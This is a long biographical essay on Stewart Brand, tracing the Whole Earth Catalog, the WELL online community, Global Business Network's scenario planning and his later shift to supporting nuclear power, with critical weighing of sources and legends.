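# Stewart Brand: A Career from the Whole Earth Catalog to the Long Now Foundation

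## How did a Stanford biologist come to publish the Whole Earth Catalog?

Stewart Brand, born in Rockford, Illinois, in 1938, is an American editor and writer. His best-known work is the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a large-format guide to books, tools and suppliers that he first published in autumn 1968. He later helped start the WELL, an early online community, and the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking.

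The Catalog's first readers belonged to the counterculture, the movement of mostly young Americans in the 1960s and early 1970s who rejected mainstream institutions and tried other ways of living. Its back-to-the-land movement left the cities to farm and build, often in communes whose members shared land and work. In The Ezra Klein Show's *Stewart Brand, Silicon Valley's Favorite Prophet, on Life's Most Important Principle* (2026), Brand recalled that many students had found the prosperous 1950s bland and decided they had to reinvent civilisation. He made the Catalog for them because most were college dropouts who had not grown up on a farm or ranch and, as he put it, "didn't know how anything worked".

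### Biology, the Army and the Trips Festival

Brand graduated from Stanford University with a biology degree in 1960. One of his teachers was Paul Ehrlich, then a butterfly specialist and later famous for *The Population Bomb* (1968). The media scholar Fred Turner, in *Stewart Brand Meets the Cybernetic Counterculture* (2006), argues that Ehrlich gave Brand a way out of his fear of losing his individuality. In his 1957 diary, Brand had imagined a Soviet invasion reducing him to a gear in a machine, and he dreaded working in an American office almost as much. Ehrlich taught that individuals, populations and landscapes form systems that stay ordered without anyone in command. On that view, the Soviet state and the large corporation both looked like monocultures, which suppress the individual variation that evolution needs.

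Turner's reading fits Brand's own account. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Stewart Brand on Starting Things and Staying Curious* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen asked Brand how he became a decentralist, and Brand pointed to Darwinian evolution as the most decentralised thing imaginable. But he added that nobody had asked him that before and that he had probably just talked himself into the answer.

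After Stanford, Brand spent two years in the Army as an infantry officer. He told EconTalk (2026) that he trained as a parachutist and taught infantry skills, including rifle training. He entered Ranger school, the Army's course for elite light infantry, but quit halfway. Turner quotes a diary entry describing the Rangers as "admirable but wrongly zealous". Brand finished his service as an Army photographer, and has since credited the military with making him competent at organising things.

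On weekend leaves from Fort Dix, New Jersey, Brand visited the Manhattan loft of the painter Steve Durkee. Durkee belonged to USCO (short for "US company"), a group of artists who worked anonymously and filled rooms with film, slides, lights and random sound all at once. Brand worked with them and lived for a time in the steeple of their converted church north of the city. In 1963 he went to an Oregon reservation to take photographs, where he expected relics and found working cowboys rounding up wild horses. He drew on that visit and later ones to make a multimedia show, *America Needs Indians*, which he performed from 1964 to 1966.

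In California, Brand joined the circle of the Merry Pranksters, the troupe around the novelist Ken Kesey that travelled in a painted bus and held parties where people took LSD, which was still legal. With Kesey and the composer Ramón Sender Barayón, Brand produced the Trips Festival at Longshoremen's Hall in San Francisco in January 1966. The programme combined rock bands with light shows, and the Grateful Dead gave one of their first San Francisco performances there. An estimated 10,000 people came, many of whom had not known there were so many others like them. Within a year, the city's Haight-Ashbury district was the centre of the counterculture.

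### The button and the photograph

A month after the festival, Brand took 100 micrograms of LSD and sat on the roof of his building in North Beach, looking at the skyline. In *Why Haven't We Seen a Photograph of the Whole Earth Yet?* (2026), an account he wrote in 1976, Brand recalled that the buildings did not seem parallel, because the ground curved beneath them. He remembered a lecture by Buckminster Fuller, the engineer who popularised the geodesic dome. Fuller believed that people behave badly because they perceive the Earth as flat and infinite. Brand thought a colour photograph of the planet would correct that perception.

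Brand considered putting a demand for the photograph on a button, then chose a question instead, to exploit "the great American resource of paranoia". It read: "Why haven't we seen a photograph of the whole Earth yet?" He ordered several hundred buttons and posters and mailed buttons to NASA officials, members of Congress, Soviet scientists and Fuller. He also sold them for 25 cents at the gate of the University of California in Berkeley, wearing a white jumpsuit, a top hat and a luminous sandwich board. The dean's office threw him off campus, and the *San Francisco Chronicle* reported it. He went on to Stanford, Columbia, Harvard and MIT. A history published by Long Now reprints a *Village Voice* exchange in which a Columbia student asked whether such a picture would eliminate slums, or meanness. "Maybe not," Brand said, but it might tell people something about themselves, and she bought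 a button.

History of Information's *Stewart Brand Issues "The Whole Earth Catalog"* records that the colour image on the first Catalog's cover came from the ATS-3 satellite in November 1967. The cover note of the *Last Whole Earth Catalog* dates its own picture, from the Apollo 4 mission, to 9 November of the same year. Both pictures date from twenty-one months after the afternoon on the roof. In a popular version of the story, Brand's campaign persuaded NASA to release a photograph of the whole Earth. Big Think, introducing an interview with Brand, wrongly dates the release to 1966 and credits him with having "successfully lobbied" the agency for it.

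The gap is long enough for Brand to have had some influence, but other evidence counts against it. ATS-3 was a test satellite for weather and communications equipment, and Apollo 4 was the first flight of the Saturn V moon rocket; neither was launched to take a portrait of the planet. NASA was also photographing the Earth piece by piece before Brand had printed anything, and his first Catalog recommended the agency's book of 243 colour pictures from the Gemini flights of 1965. The Space Review does describe earlier managers who sneered at "tourist" photographs, so that John Glenn had to take a drugstore camera into orbit, but it credits the improvement to Richard Underwood, who came to head a small photography group advising the agency.

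When Klein put the legend to him in April 2026, Brand replied that the campaign "didn't really get NASA to do that". He claimed only that it had helped a lot of people understand the picture once they saw it, which is plausible, though impossible to measure. He made a much larger claim to Big Think, saying that the photograph created the environmental movement, but Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* had already appeared in 1962.

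### How the Catalog worked

Alta's *Access to Success* places the idea for the Catalog in March 1968, on a flight home from the funeral of Brand's father. He made notes for a business that would combine a mail-order catalog with a shop in a truck. The Portola Institute, an educational nonprofit in Menlo Park run by Richard Raymond, took on the project. Brand and Lois Jennings, a mathematician who worked on the Catalog with him, drove a 1963 Dodge truck around the communes as the Whole Earth Truck Store, selling and lending tools and books. The store later moved into a permanent shop in Menlo Park.

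The first issue had 64 oversized pages, cost $5, and carried the motto "access to tools". According to the opening page of the Whole Earth Catalog (1968), an item had to be useful as a tool, relevant to independent education, high in quality or low in cost, not yet common knowledge, and easy to get by mail. The Whole Earth Catalog (1970) shows that by that spring the editors had dropped the rule about common knowledge and kept the other four. They arranged the listings in seven sections: whole systems, shelter and land use, industry and craft, communications, community, nomadics, and learning. A Hewlett-Packard programmable calculator appeared in the same issue as kerosene lamps and a beekeeping manual.

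Most of the catalog's "tools" were books. Brand told EconTalk this was because his generation had stopped listening to parents, experts and even neighbours, so they learned to fix a Volkswagen from a mechanic's book instead of from a mechanic.

The entry for *Geology Illustrated* in the first issue is typical. The reviewer, Larry McCombs, wrote that John S. Shelton had used some 400 of his aerial photographs to ask how each landform came about. McCombs thought the book worth buying for the pictures and design alone, and said that buyers would probably become interested in geology whatever their original intentions. Beside the review the editors pasted sample photographs and a passage in which Shelton explains how to study them, so readers could judge the book for themselves. The entry ended with the date (1966), length (434 pages), price ($10.00 postpaid) and address of the publisher, W.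 H. Freeman in San Francisco, followed by "or Whole Earth Catalog", since customers could order from either. The book qualified as a tool because someone could learn geology from it without enrolling anywhere.

The editors admitted when they could not judge an item. Of *Space Structures*, a 1,233-page engineering reference priced at $46.50, they wrote that it would either help readers or discourage them, depending on how far into construction they were. They asked for an informed review and promised to drop the book if none came. In a later issue of the Whole Earth Catalog, they turned such requests into a system. They offered $10 for each accepted review of 200 to 300 words, credited both the reviewer and whoever had first suggested the item, and told contributors that polish did not matter. Between the main editions they published a cheaper *Difficult But Possible Supplement*, which carried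 readers' comments and listed new items that needed a reviewer.

Brand borrowed the tone and typeface of the L.L. Bean mail-order catalogue. He told Conversations with Tyler that he admired how it would describe a belt as "a pretty good little leather belt for $2.25" without making claims about manhood. He printed almost no bad reviews because he thought poor products could be left to fail unmentioned, but he did correct good ones. The designer Ken Garland, in *Tool-shop for a counterculture* (2010), singles out an entry in which Larry Kafka praised his ten-year-old BMW motorcycle. Brand added a note that Kafka had since died on it in a collision with a truck, that no motorcycle protects its rider, and that he rode his own "slow".

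Two machines made it possible for a small staff to produce all this. The IBM Selectric Composer was an electric typewriter with its type on a replaceable ball, so the staff could change fonts by swapping the ball. A Polaroid copy camera turned pictures from books into page-ready prints, and the staff stuck these down with beeswax melted in an electric frying pan. Brand wrote in the magazine *Whole Earth* (1998) that the result was, as far as he could tell, the first example of desktop publishing.

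### "We are as gods"

The statement of purpose in the first issue begins, "We are as gods and might as well get used to it." By the spring of 1970 Brand had changed "used to" to "good at", and almost everyone now quotes the second version. In a 1998 essay, Brand himself attributed that version to the first issue, although the essay was printed just before a reprint that has the original wording. The change matters a little because readers now had to become skilled in using their power, not just accept it.

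Brand says in the same essay that he stole the line. The British anthropologist Edmund Leach had opened *A Runaway World?* (1968), the book of his BBC lectures, by declaring that men had become like gods and asking if it wasn't time they understood their divinity. Leach meant that science had given people mastery over their surroundings and that they should stop fearing it. He wanted people who understood what they were doing, not "bewildered amateurs", to make the long-range decisions.

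Brand kept Leach's boldness but reversed his conclusion. In his statement, he goes on to argue that power exercised from a distance, by government, big business, formal education and the church, had reached the point where its defects hid its gains. He contrasted it with a growing "intimate, personal power" of individuals to educate themselves, find their own inspiration, shape their surroundings and share the adventure with anyone interested. In 1998 he rewrote Leach's sentence to give the decisions to "amateurs who understand what they are doing".

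This was also a political position. The New Left of the time wanted ordinary people to gain power through political organisation. Brand called this referred power, because somebody else exercises it on one's behalf, and he offered tools and skills instead. His approach had a clear weakness, since a commune can dig its own well but cannot by itself stop a factory from polluting the river. Brand came to accept a version of this criticism, which others later extended to Silicon Valley. He told Cowen that the Catalog had led him into "a kind of lazy libertarianism", which he got over while working for Governor Jerry Brown of California.

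### Success, closure and the money

Brand planned to make each edition bigger, cheaper and better than the one before. The spring 1969 issue had 132 pages for $4, and the spring 1970 issue had 148 pages for $3. *The Last Whole Earth Catalog*, published in June 1971, had 448 pages for $5, or about 90 pages per dollar, compared with 13 in 1968. Brand also printed the catalog's accounts. *Money / History spread from The Last Whole Earth Catalog* (1971), preserved by The Serving Library, explains that this was the custom and that business "does best when performed as service".

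*The Last Whole Earth Catalog*, published in 1971, also accounts for the large sales figures, which sources often misdate. The usual figure is 1.5 million copies, sometimes credited to a 1972 edition. Brand published no new edition that year, but the 1971 book won the 1972 National Book Award for Contemporary Affairs, the first catalogue to do so. The Sun's *Picturing the Earth* gives 1.6 million and dates the sales to 1968, three years before the book was published. MeatballWiki, a collaborative website, spreads the same 1.6 million over several years from 1971, which is by far the most likely account.

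Brand's explanation for ending the Catalog has changed over time. In June 1971 he told Maureen Orth, who covered the closing party in *Demise of the Whole Earth Catalog* (1971), that society needed to learn the notion of stopping, and that grossing nearly $1 million on a nonprofit venture was embarrassing. In an email to June Morrall, for *1968* (1999), he said that he had been exhausted and curious to see what would happen "when you just stop a success in midstride". In 2022 he told Cowen that he had got it wrong and should have handed the Catalog to someone else. Exhaustion cannot fully explain the decision, since MoMA's *Access to Tools* dates the announcement that publication would cease to September 1969, well before the end.

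Brand expected the experiment to bring competitors rushing in to fill the gap he was leaving. In The Last Whole Earth Catalog (1971), he encouraged others to start similar services and printed instructions titled "How to Do a Whole Earth Catalog". By his own account, competitors did not rush in, and the word "Last" was the best marketing device he ever found.

Brand held the Demise Party in June 1971 at the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco. Orth counted about 1,000 guests, but one of the hosts, in a recollection reproduced on ruk.ca, remembered 1,500. There were belly dancers, a volleyball game and balloons of nitrous oxide. Late in the evening Brand, barefoot and in a monk's robe, had the master of ceremonies announce that $20,000 in hundred-dollar bills now belonged to the guests, provided they could agree by morning on something to do with it other than give it back to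 him.

People proposed a water pump for a commune, a new bus for a theatre troupe, and a lawsuit against strip mining on Native American burial grounds. One speaker began handing bills to the crowd, and about $5,000 never came back. At four in the morning, people voted on whether to spend or save the rest and tied 44 to 44. By dawn about twenty people remained, and they entrusted the money to Fred Moore, a draft resister who had burned one of his last two dollars on stage and argued that people mattered more than money.

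Orth's follow-up for *Rolling Stone*, *Whole Earth $$$ Demise Continues*, resumes the story nine months later. Moore distrusted banks and had hidden $14,905 in a place he would not disclose. He then called open meetings where anyone could get a short, interest-free loan if everyone in the room agreed. The first loan went to a group that wanted to rent a second warehouse for artists and free schools, and the group promptly banked it to earn interest. The landlords' distrust delayed the lease, so the next meeting extended the loan for 60 days and promised that the money would then go to a free high school in Berkeley and a computer group. Brand later gave Moore another $15,000, "just to see how he'd handle it".

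The party money was a small part of what the Catalog earned. In November 1971 Brand and Raymond called a meeting that led to the Point Foundation, a nonprofit to give the profits away. Its board included Bill English, who had built the first computer mouse with Douglas Engelbart, and the conservationist Huey Johnson. One of its first large grants, in 1972, paid for a group of scientists, activists and Native Americans to attend the United Nations environment conference in Stockholm. Another helped Johnson start the Trust for Public Land, which buys land to keep it open. Brand returned to the Catalog's format in 1974 with the *Whole Earth Epilog* and again in 1980, and Point later became the publisher of the Catalog's successors.

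The Catalog's most famous admirer was Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple. In his 2005 commencement speech at Stanford he called it one of the bibles of his generation and "sort of like Google in paperback form", and he ended with the farewell from the back cover of the 1974 *Epilog*: "Stay hungry. Stay foolish." The comparison with Google is misleading in one respect, because a search engine indexes nearly everything, whereas Brand's reviewers left out whatever they did not admire. Brand told Klein that the Catalog gave its readers agency, and he now prefers to compare it with YouTube, where people watch a stranger mend something and find that they can do it too.

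Agency was not enough to keep the communes going. "They all failed," Brand said in the same interview, though he added that they had been "highly educational". The men had built domes while the women carried water, cooked and looked after the children, an arrangement that could not last. Free love caused problems. The countryside bored people who never got to know their neighbours, and most of them went back to the cities. *The Complicated Legacy of Stewart Brand's "Whole Earth Catalog"* gives more prosaic causes: badly managed resources, factions and lack of money. Not every commune failed, however. The Lama Foundation, a New Mexico community that published the *Dome Cookbook* listed in the first Catalog, was still going half a century later.

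## How did Brand carry the Catalog's ideas into computing and business?

### Engelbart's demonstration and the Spacewar Olympics

The Catalog's office in Menlo Park was a few blocks from the Augmentation Research Center at the Stanford Research Institute. Douglas Engelbart ran the center, where engineers were developing computers as tools to help people think and work together. The Defense Department paid for much of his work. Brand knew the group through Richard Raymond and through parties at Bill English's house. On 9 December 1968, a few months after the first Catalog came out, he operated a video camera for them at a computer conference in San Francisco.

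Engelbart sat on stage before 3,000 engineers and worked on a text with a mouse, keyboard and screen, a combination nobody had shown in public before. Telephone lines and microwave channels connected him to a terminal at the institute. He jumped between linked documents and showed that people far apart could work on the same document. Turner, in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006), reports that Brand remembered his part as "just a gig, a one-shot deal". Turner still sees a likeness between Engelbart's links and the Catalog, where every entry led to other books and people. But the first Catalog was already in print, so the demonstration cannot have shaped its design.

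Brand wrote more about computers in *Spacewar*, a 1972 article for *Rolling Stone*. It opens by announcing that computers are coming to the people, and that this is good news, "maybe the best since psychedelics". Brand had organised a tournament at Stanford's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, with free beer, and a magazine subscription as first prize. About twenty players took turns at Spacewar, a game that Steve Russell and other young programmers had written at MIT in 1961–62. In the game, spaceships fire torpedoes at one another while falling towards a sun. The players were hackers, which then meant programmers who happily stayed up all night with a machine.

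Brand also visited Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where Alan Kay was designing the Dynabook, a portable computer about the size of a Whole Earth Catalog that was to cost under $500. He described the ARPA Net, the forerunner of the internet, which then linked some twenty computer centres. In San Francisco he met Pam Hart, whose group, Resource One, had persuaded a company to give it a computer for community use. Hart told him that the group had borrowed $8,000 from the Catalog, which Brand had not known. The loan came from the money he had given away at the Demise Party.

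Many of Brand's predictions were good. He expected news on household terminals to replace newspapers in their existing form, and music sent over the network to replace record shops. He also saw that people would use computers mainly to communicate with each other. He was less right about who would be in charge. "When computers become available to everybody, the hackers take over," he wrote, but most people who later bought a computer never programmed it. The Dynabook, which Kay thought could be ready in two or three years, never went on sale.

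### Software, hackers and the price of information

In 1984 Brand extended the Catalog's reviews from goods such as wood stoves and geology books to computer programs. Doubleday published the *Whole Earth Software Catalog*, and a quarterly magazine, the *Whole Earth Software Review*, accompanied it. Both lost money. The magazine lasted three issues and the catalog two editions. Programs changed too fast for a printed book, and within months of the first edition Brand published a "Version 1.1" of it elsewhere. The magazine also refused the industry advertising that its competitors depended on. In January 1985 Brand merged the magazine with *CoEvolution Quarterly*, the ecological magazine he had started in 1974, to form the *Whole Earth Review*.

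Brand's other venture that year, the Hackers Conference, did better and became an annual event. It began when Brand and his colleagues read Steven Levy's book *Hackers* and invited the programmers in it to a gathering in Marin County, north of San Francisco. There Brand made his second most quoted remark, after "We are as gods". He said that information wants to be expensive, because the right information in the right place can change your life, but that it also wants to be free, because the cost of getting it out keeps falling.

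Brand was talking about price. A program that saves a business weeks of work is worth hundreds of dollars to that business, yet anyone can copy the disk for almost nothing. The seller will try to charge what the program is worth, and buyers will be tempted to pay only what a copy costs. Most people repeat only the second half of Brand's remark, which then sounds like a demand to abolish copyright. *Tech legend Stewart Brand on Musk, Bezos and his extraordinary life* (Rose, 2026) quotes it this way. Brand expected the dispute to continue, and he later wrote that each new round of devices would make it worse.

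Brand based *The Media Lab* (1987) on a stay at the MIT laboratory of the same name. Its director, Nicholas Negroponte, believed that broadcasting, publishing and computing were merging into one industry. Brand described the prototypes that Negroponte's researchers were building on that assumption, including a newspaper that a computer would assemble for a single reader.

### The WELL

The idea for the WELL came from Larry Brilliant, a physician who had worked on the campaign against smallpox in India. His company, Network Technologies International (NETI), sold software for written group discussions, but few people wanted it. *The World's Most Influential Online Community (And It's Not AOL)* (Hafner, 1997) describes the offer Brilliant made Brand over lunch in autumn 1984. NETI would supply a $150,000 computer and $100,000 worth of software, Brand would only have to recruit the users, and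 his Point Foundation would own half of the business.

Brilliant wanted to put every item in the Catalog online and let readers discuss it. Brand wanted a broader crowd that included hackers and journalists, and he offered reporters free accounts. He had already used an academic discussion system whose regulars made a point of meeting in person, so he aimed the new service at the San Francisco Bay Area. He named it the Whole Earth 'Lectronic Link. He hired Matthew McClure, once the Catalog's chief typesetter, as its first director. McClure had just spent twelve years on The Farm, a commune in Tennessee. Two more Farm veterans, Cliff Figallo and John Coate, later ran the service.

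The WELL opened to the public on 1 April 1985. Members dialled in by modem and chose a conference, such as Sexuality, Future or Unix, each with a host who kept the talk going. Each conference was divided into topics, and replies to a topic appeared in the order they arrived. Replies did not expire, so a newcomer could read the whole discussion before joining in. Members could delete their own posts, but a blank marked each deletion.

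Pernick, who compiled a timeline of the service, gives the opening price as $8 a month plus $2 an hour. At that price, ten hours a month cost $28, or $2.80 an hour. This fits the writer Howard Rheingold's account on The WELL's site. He says he joined because it cost about $3 an hour, when other services charged five or ten times as much.

Brand made two rules for the WELL. Members could call themselves anything they liked, but the system linked every login to a real name. The second rule, "You own your own words", was shown to everyone who logged on. Brand told Hafner that he had been thinking about what could go wrong and wanted the individual, not the WELL, to take the blame for a post. Gail Williams, who managed the conferences for years, recalled that some members also read the sentence as a statement of copyright, and others as a warning that they would have to live down anything heinous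 they wrote.

The WELL had about 500 members in 1986 and 2,000 by the end of 1987, when it made a small profit. Grateful Dead fans accounted for between a third and a half of its activity that year. The computer was meant to handle 40 callers but became very slow with about eight, and members eventually paid $28,000 of their bills in advance to help buy a new one. By 1993 the WELL had 7,000 members and a staff of 12, and grossed $2 million a year. It was still small compared with America Online, which started in the same year as the WELL and had 100,000 subscribers by 1991.

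Brand's theory was "that everybody plays until we find out what is unplayable behavior". The staff encountered such behavior in 1986, when Mark Ethan Smith flooded conferences with abusive replies, some hundreds of lines long, and telephoned members at home. Figallo and Coate spent hours on the phone trying to calm things down, and finally closed the account. The two managers first noticed members using the word "community" during this quarrel, when people complained that Smith was destroying theirs.

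Three years later Tom Mandel, a futurist and one of the most prolific members, sent a stream of abuse to his former fiancée, Maria Syndicus, and then used a maintenance program to cut off her sessions. Figallo suspended him. Mandel then deleted two conferences, and the backups were useless. Mandel was back within about a month. The managers valued him because he started arguments, and arguments kept people logged on at $2 an hour. The same members could also be very kind. They sat up online with the father of a boy who had leukaemia, and when a member fell into a coma in New Delhi they helped arrange the equipment and flight that got her home.

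Bruce Katz, who had made his money from walking shoes, bought NETI's half of the WELL in 1991 for $175,000 and Point's half in 1994 for $750,000. He improved the equipment but angered members with a plan for regional branches, which they called "McWells". The online magazine *Salon* bought the WELL in 1999. It had 4,000 subscribers in 2005, according to a headline on the WELL's own list of press coverage, and 2,693 by 2012. That year eleven long-time members bought it for $400,000, and it is still running.

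Hafner's title may overstate the WELL's influence. Her article appeared in *Wired*, whose executive editor, Kevin Kelly, sat on the WELL's board. Brand's free accounts had also led dozens of journalists to write about a business with, in her words, "roughly the cash flow of a convenience store". Some of the WELL's influence is easy to trace, though. John Perry Barlow and Mitch Kapor planned the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, after Kapor read Barlow's post about a visit from the FBI. Craig Newmark has said that the way members helped one another for free inspired Craigslist.

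### Global Business Network and scenario planning

Brand did not stay to manage any of this, and by the summer of 1986 he was running small conferences on how organisations learn for Royal Dutch Shell, AT&T and Volvo. These led to Global Business Network (GBN), a consultancy he founded in Berkeley with Peter Schwartz, Jay Ogilvy, Napier Collyns and Lawrence Wilkinson. The Computer History Museum's *Stewart Brand* dates its founding to 1987, while other accounts give 1988. Schwartz had just headed scenario planning at Shell for four years.

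GBN sold companies access to interesting people. By 1998 nearly 100 clients, including IBM, AT&T and the government of Singapore, were each paying $35,000 a year for workshops, a monthly book and contact with more than a hundred outside experts, among them the musician Brian Eno and the anthropologist Mary Catherine Bateson. Custom scenarios cost extra. Many of the experts talked to one another in a private conference on the WELL.

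Scenario planning means preparing for several plausible futures instead of forecasting one. It starts from a question. For a report that GBN wrote with the Rockefeller Foundation in 2010, the question was how technology might affect poor countries over the next fifteen to twenty years. The planners list the forces that bear on the answer and set aside those they can take for granted, such as population growth. From the rest they choose the two that matter most and are hardest to predict. In this case they chose how closely governments and economies would work together, and how well societies would adapt to change. Each could go either way, which gave four futures:

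| | Societies adapt badly | Societies adapt well |
|---|---|---|
| **Close cooperation** | *Lock Step*: governments tighten control and innovation slows | *Clever Together*: countries solve shared problems jointly |
| **Weak cooperation** | *Hack Attack*: governments weaken and criminals thrive | *Smart Scramble*: poor communities improvise local solutions |

The planners then write a story about each future, with events that could plausibly lead to it, and test their plans in all four. For example, a single national database of patients' records, built by a charity, would work well in Clever Together. In Lock Step the government might use it to watch people, in Hack Attack thieves would break into it, and in Smart Scramble nobody could afford to run it. If each clinic kept its own records and shared them when it had a connection, the system would be less efficient in Clever Together but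 usable in all four futures. Finally, the planners pick early signs of each future and watch for them. Brand told Rose that people can also look for signs of the future they want and "lean differentially" towards it.

The usual evidence for scenario planning is Shell, where Pierre Wack's team described a sharp rise in oil prices before the 1973 crisis. But that is one success, chosen in hindsight, and Shell may have done well for other reasons. Some experiments suggest that working through scenarios makes people less prone to certain errors of judgement. But the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that scenarios could lead political experts to give rival outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent, because each story made its own ending seem more likely. It seems that scenarios can help managers think more flexibly, but that nobody has convincingly shown that they make companies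 perform better.

Outsiders also tend to read the scenarios as predictions. The Lock Step scenario begins with an influenza pandemic, and in 2020 people shared it as proof that somebody had planned Covid-19. Monitor, a larger consultancy, had bought GBN in 2000 and dropped the memberships. GBN closed after Deloitte took over the bankrupt Monitor in January 2013.

### Was it all one project?

Turner begins by asking why Americans' view of computers changed. In 1964, students at Berkeley hung punched computer cards around their necks to protest against being treated as data. Thirty years later, many Americans thought of the computer as a machine for setting individuals free. Smaller and cheaper hardware made that change possible, but Turner points out that an office can just as easily use desktop computers to watch its staff more closely, so somebody had to connect computers with the idea of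 freedom.

Turner credits Brand and the people around him with carrying the Catalog's ideas into computing and business. He uses the name New Communalists for the part of the counterculture that founded communes while others marched and organised. They had given up on politics and expected tools and changed minds to change society instead. Brand put them in touch with engineers through what Turner calls "network forums", which were publications, meetings or computer systems where people from separate worlds came to share a language. Commune dwellers who saw calculators beside deerskin jackets in the Catalog could feel that they were part of the technical future, and engineers could think of their circuits as tools of liberation. The WELL and GBN later brought in journalists and executives.

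*Wired*, founded in 1993, then brought this outlook to a much larger public. Kelly, who had edited the *Whole Earth Review*, filled its pages with people from the WELL and GBN and with advocates of deregulation. One cover featured the Republican politician Newt Gingrich. In Turner's view, the New Communalists already had much in common with the Republicans of the 1990s, because they had liked technology, enterprise and small self-reliant groups from the start and had disliked government. He therefore does not think that business had corrupted the counterculture.

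The overlap in people is hard to dispute. Former communards ran the WELL, Mandel belonged to both the WELL and GBN, and Katz knew the WELL chiefly through GBN's private conference. In 1995 Brand published an essay in *Time*, headlined "We Owe It All to the Hippies", which traced the personal computer and the internet to the counterculture. Turner replies that military research had produced much of the technology, and the free and easy style of work too. Brand's own reporting from 1972 also supports Turner. It praised the Defense Department's "astonishingly enlightened research program" and quoted Kay's guess that the program had paid for 90 per cent of the good work in computer science.

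The political part of the argument is weaker. Telephone companies and Republicans had their own reasons to want deregulation, and it is hard to say how much they needed Brand's friends to make it look attractive. Also, not everyone in the network avoided politics. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which grew directly out of the WELL, went to court and argued with Congress.

In 2018 Brand told the *New Yorker* that he was "post-libertarian", and he attributed the change to his years with Governor Brown and to *The Fifth Risk*, Michael Lewis's book about the unglamorous work of federal agencies. His account is credible, but it does little to weaken Turner's case. Brand worked for Brown in the late 1970s, before the WELL, GBN or *Wired* existed, and Turner's argument concerns what people took away from those places, regardless of Brand's private views on government.

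Brand remains mostly pleased with the internet. He told The Ezra Klein Show in April 2026 that Wikipedia, the Internet Archive and YouTube had surpassed what he and his friends dreamed of. He also agreed with the writer Cory Doctorow that companies such as Amazon and Google increasingly put paid content ahead of what people asked for. He wants governments to make manufacturers let owners repair what they buy, which is not a libertarian position.

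Brand admitted that the early enthusiasts had not fully foreseen how badly people would treat one another online. He attributed this to people not being in the same room, where somebody could punch them. That explanation only partly fits the WELL's history, since its members used their real names and met at monthly parties. When Mandel and Syndicus first took to the WELL, they worked in adjoining offices and banged on the wall when something interesting came up.

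## Why did Brand come to support nuclear power and the revival of extinct species?

### CoEvolution Quarterly and the space colonies

Brand started *CoEvolution Quarterly* in 1974 with profits from the Catalog and ran it from Sausalito, California, for ten years. The title refers to the way two species can shape each other's evolution, as flowers and bees do. The Point Foundation published the magazine, which carried no advertising and relied on subscriptions. Its circulation was only about 17,000 in 1975.

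Two consecutive issues from that year feature in Whole Earth Redux's *Should We Stay or Should We Go?* (2025). In the summer, the chemist James Lovelock and the microbiologist Lynn Margulis presented the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things help keep the Earth's air and climate fit for life. In the autumn, the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed that people start moving to huge rotating cylinders in space, built largely from material mined on the Moon, with rivers and farmland inside and sunlight for power. He thought the first could be ready before 1990, and Brand put the price at $100 billion. According to *Securing Adjustable Climate*, Point had already given O'Neill seed money for an event in 1974.

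Brand admitted in CoEvolution Quarterly's *Comments on O'Neill's Space Colonies* (1976) that he had deliberately printed all of his enthusiasm for space colonies and few of his misgivings. He wanted to unsettle environmentalists, himself included, who had "come to love our famous problems". He also argued that the colonists would endanger only themselves, would take resources from nobody else, and might learn to look after Earth's ecosystem by running a closed one. Much later, in Reason's *The Visionary*, he said he had seen the colonies as communes in space, and so as consistent with the Catalog.

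Brand paid well-known people $30 each for their opinions, and slightly more were against than in favor. The astronaut Rusty Schweickart called O'Neill his hero, while the historian Lewis Mumford saw only "infantile fantasies". Of the 170 ordinary readers who wrote in, 122 approved, nearly all of them college students.

The farmer and poet Wendell Berry objected most forcefully. He argued that Americans had already ruined their own frontier because they believed its land was endless. People, he wrote, are "destructive in proportion to their supposition of abundance". In an angry letter to Brand, printed with the replies in *The Debate Sharpens* (Berry, 1976), he added that taxpayers, including the small farmers and craft workers whom the Catalog had encouraged, would have to fund the scheme, while the money and power would go to government and large corporations.

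Berry also distrusted large technical solutions in general, and used the flush toilet as his example. It removes excrement from the house but pollutes the water and deprives the soil of nutrients. People then need sewage plants and chemical fertiliser, which cause further problems. Berry's family composted their excrement with sawdust and returned it to the fields.

Brand replied that he was an editor, not an astronaut, and that his job was to raise questions. Berry answered that Brand had been acting more as an advocate, a fair criticism given what Brand had admitted about his method. Brand also proposed choosing between technologies by taking the path that leaves the most choices open, a rule he borrowed from the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster. In the same exchange, Brand wrote that nuclear energy "can be stopped" and should be.

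Brand later conceded that his prediction of mass travel to space within a decade or two was "just wrong", because launches cost so much. His concession doesn't settle the argument with Berry, who would have opposed the colonies even if they had been cheap.

From 1977 to 1979, Brand advised Governor Jerry Brown of California part-time on energy and the environment. Renewable Energy Magazine describes him as an outspoken opponent of nuclear power in those years. He introduced Brown to Schweickart and to the physicist Art Rosenfeld, who got the state to take energy conservation seriously. Brand told Reason that, as a result, Californians emit half as much greenhouse gas per person as residents of any other state. That is an exaggeration, since New Yorkers emit about as little. He also came to think that elected officials were often harmful and career civil servants were excellent, an opinion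 that mattered later, when he wanted governments to do much more.

### The change of mind

Brand announced new views in *Environmental Heresies* (2005), an essay for MIT Technology Review. He predicted that within ten years the mainstream of the environmental movement would reverse its position on population growth, cities, genetic engineering and nuclear power. He divided the movement into romantics, who identify with nature and hate to admit mistakes, and scientists, who admit them as part of the job. This division is too neat, since his most persistent critic on nuclear power, Amory Lovins, is a physicist who argues mainly from costs.

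Brand changed his mind about nuclear power partly because of his consulting work. MIT Technology Review's *Terraforming Earth* (2010) reports that in 2003 the Pentagon asked Global Business Network for scenarios of abrupt climate change. Ancient ice showed that temperatures had sometimes shifted very fast, and Brand concluded that this could happen again at any time. In a talk published as *We Are as Gods and Have to Get Good at It* (2009), he said that he had opposed nuclear power out of "borrowed thinking", without asking what people would use instead, which was mostly coal. However, he told Carrington in *For Brand, a new shade of green* that he would now favour nuclear power even without climate change.

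He set out the full argument in *Whole Earth Discipline: An Ecopragmatist Manifesto* (2009), using "ecopragmatism" to mean judging technologies by their results, whether or not they seem natural. He also revised the Catalog's opening line to say that people "have to" get good at being gods. He explained that in 1968 photographs from space had offered a godlike view of the planet, and people could do what they liked with it, but climate change had since made getting good at the role a necessity. The Catalog had trusted individuals with tools, but Brand now looked to governments, because only they could make coal illegal and rebuild whole energy systems. He hoped the governments of America, Europe, India and China would do so together.

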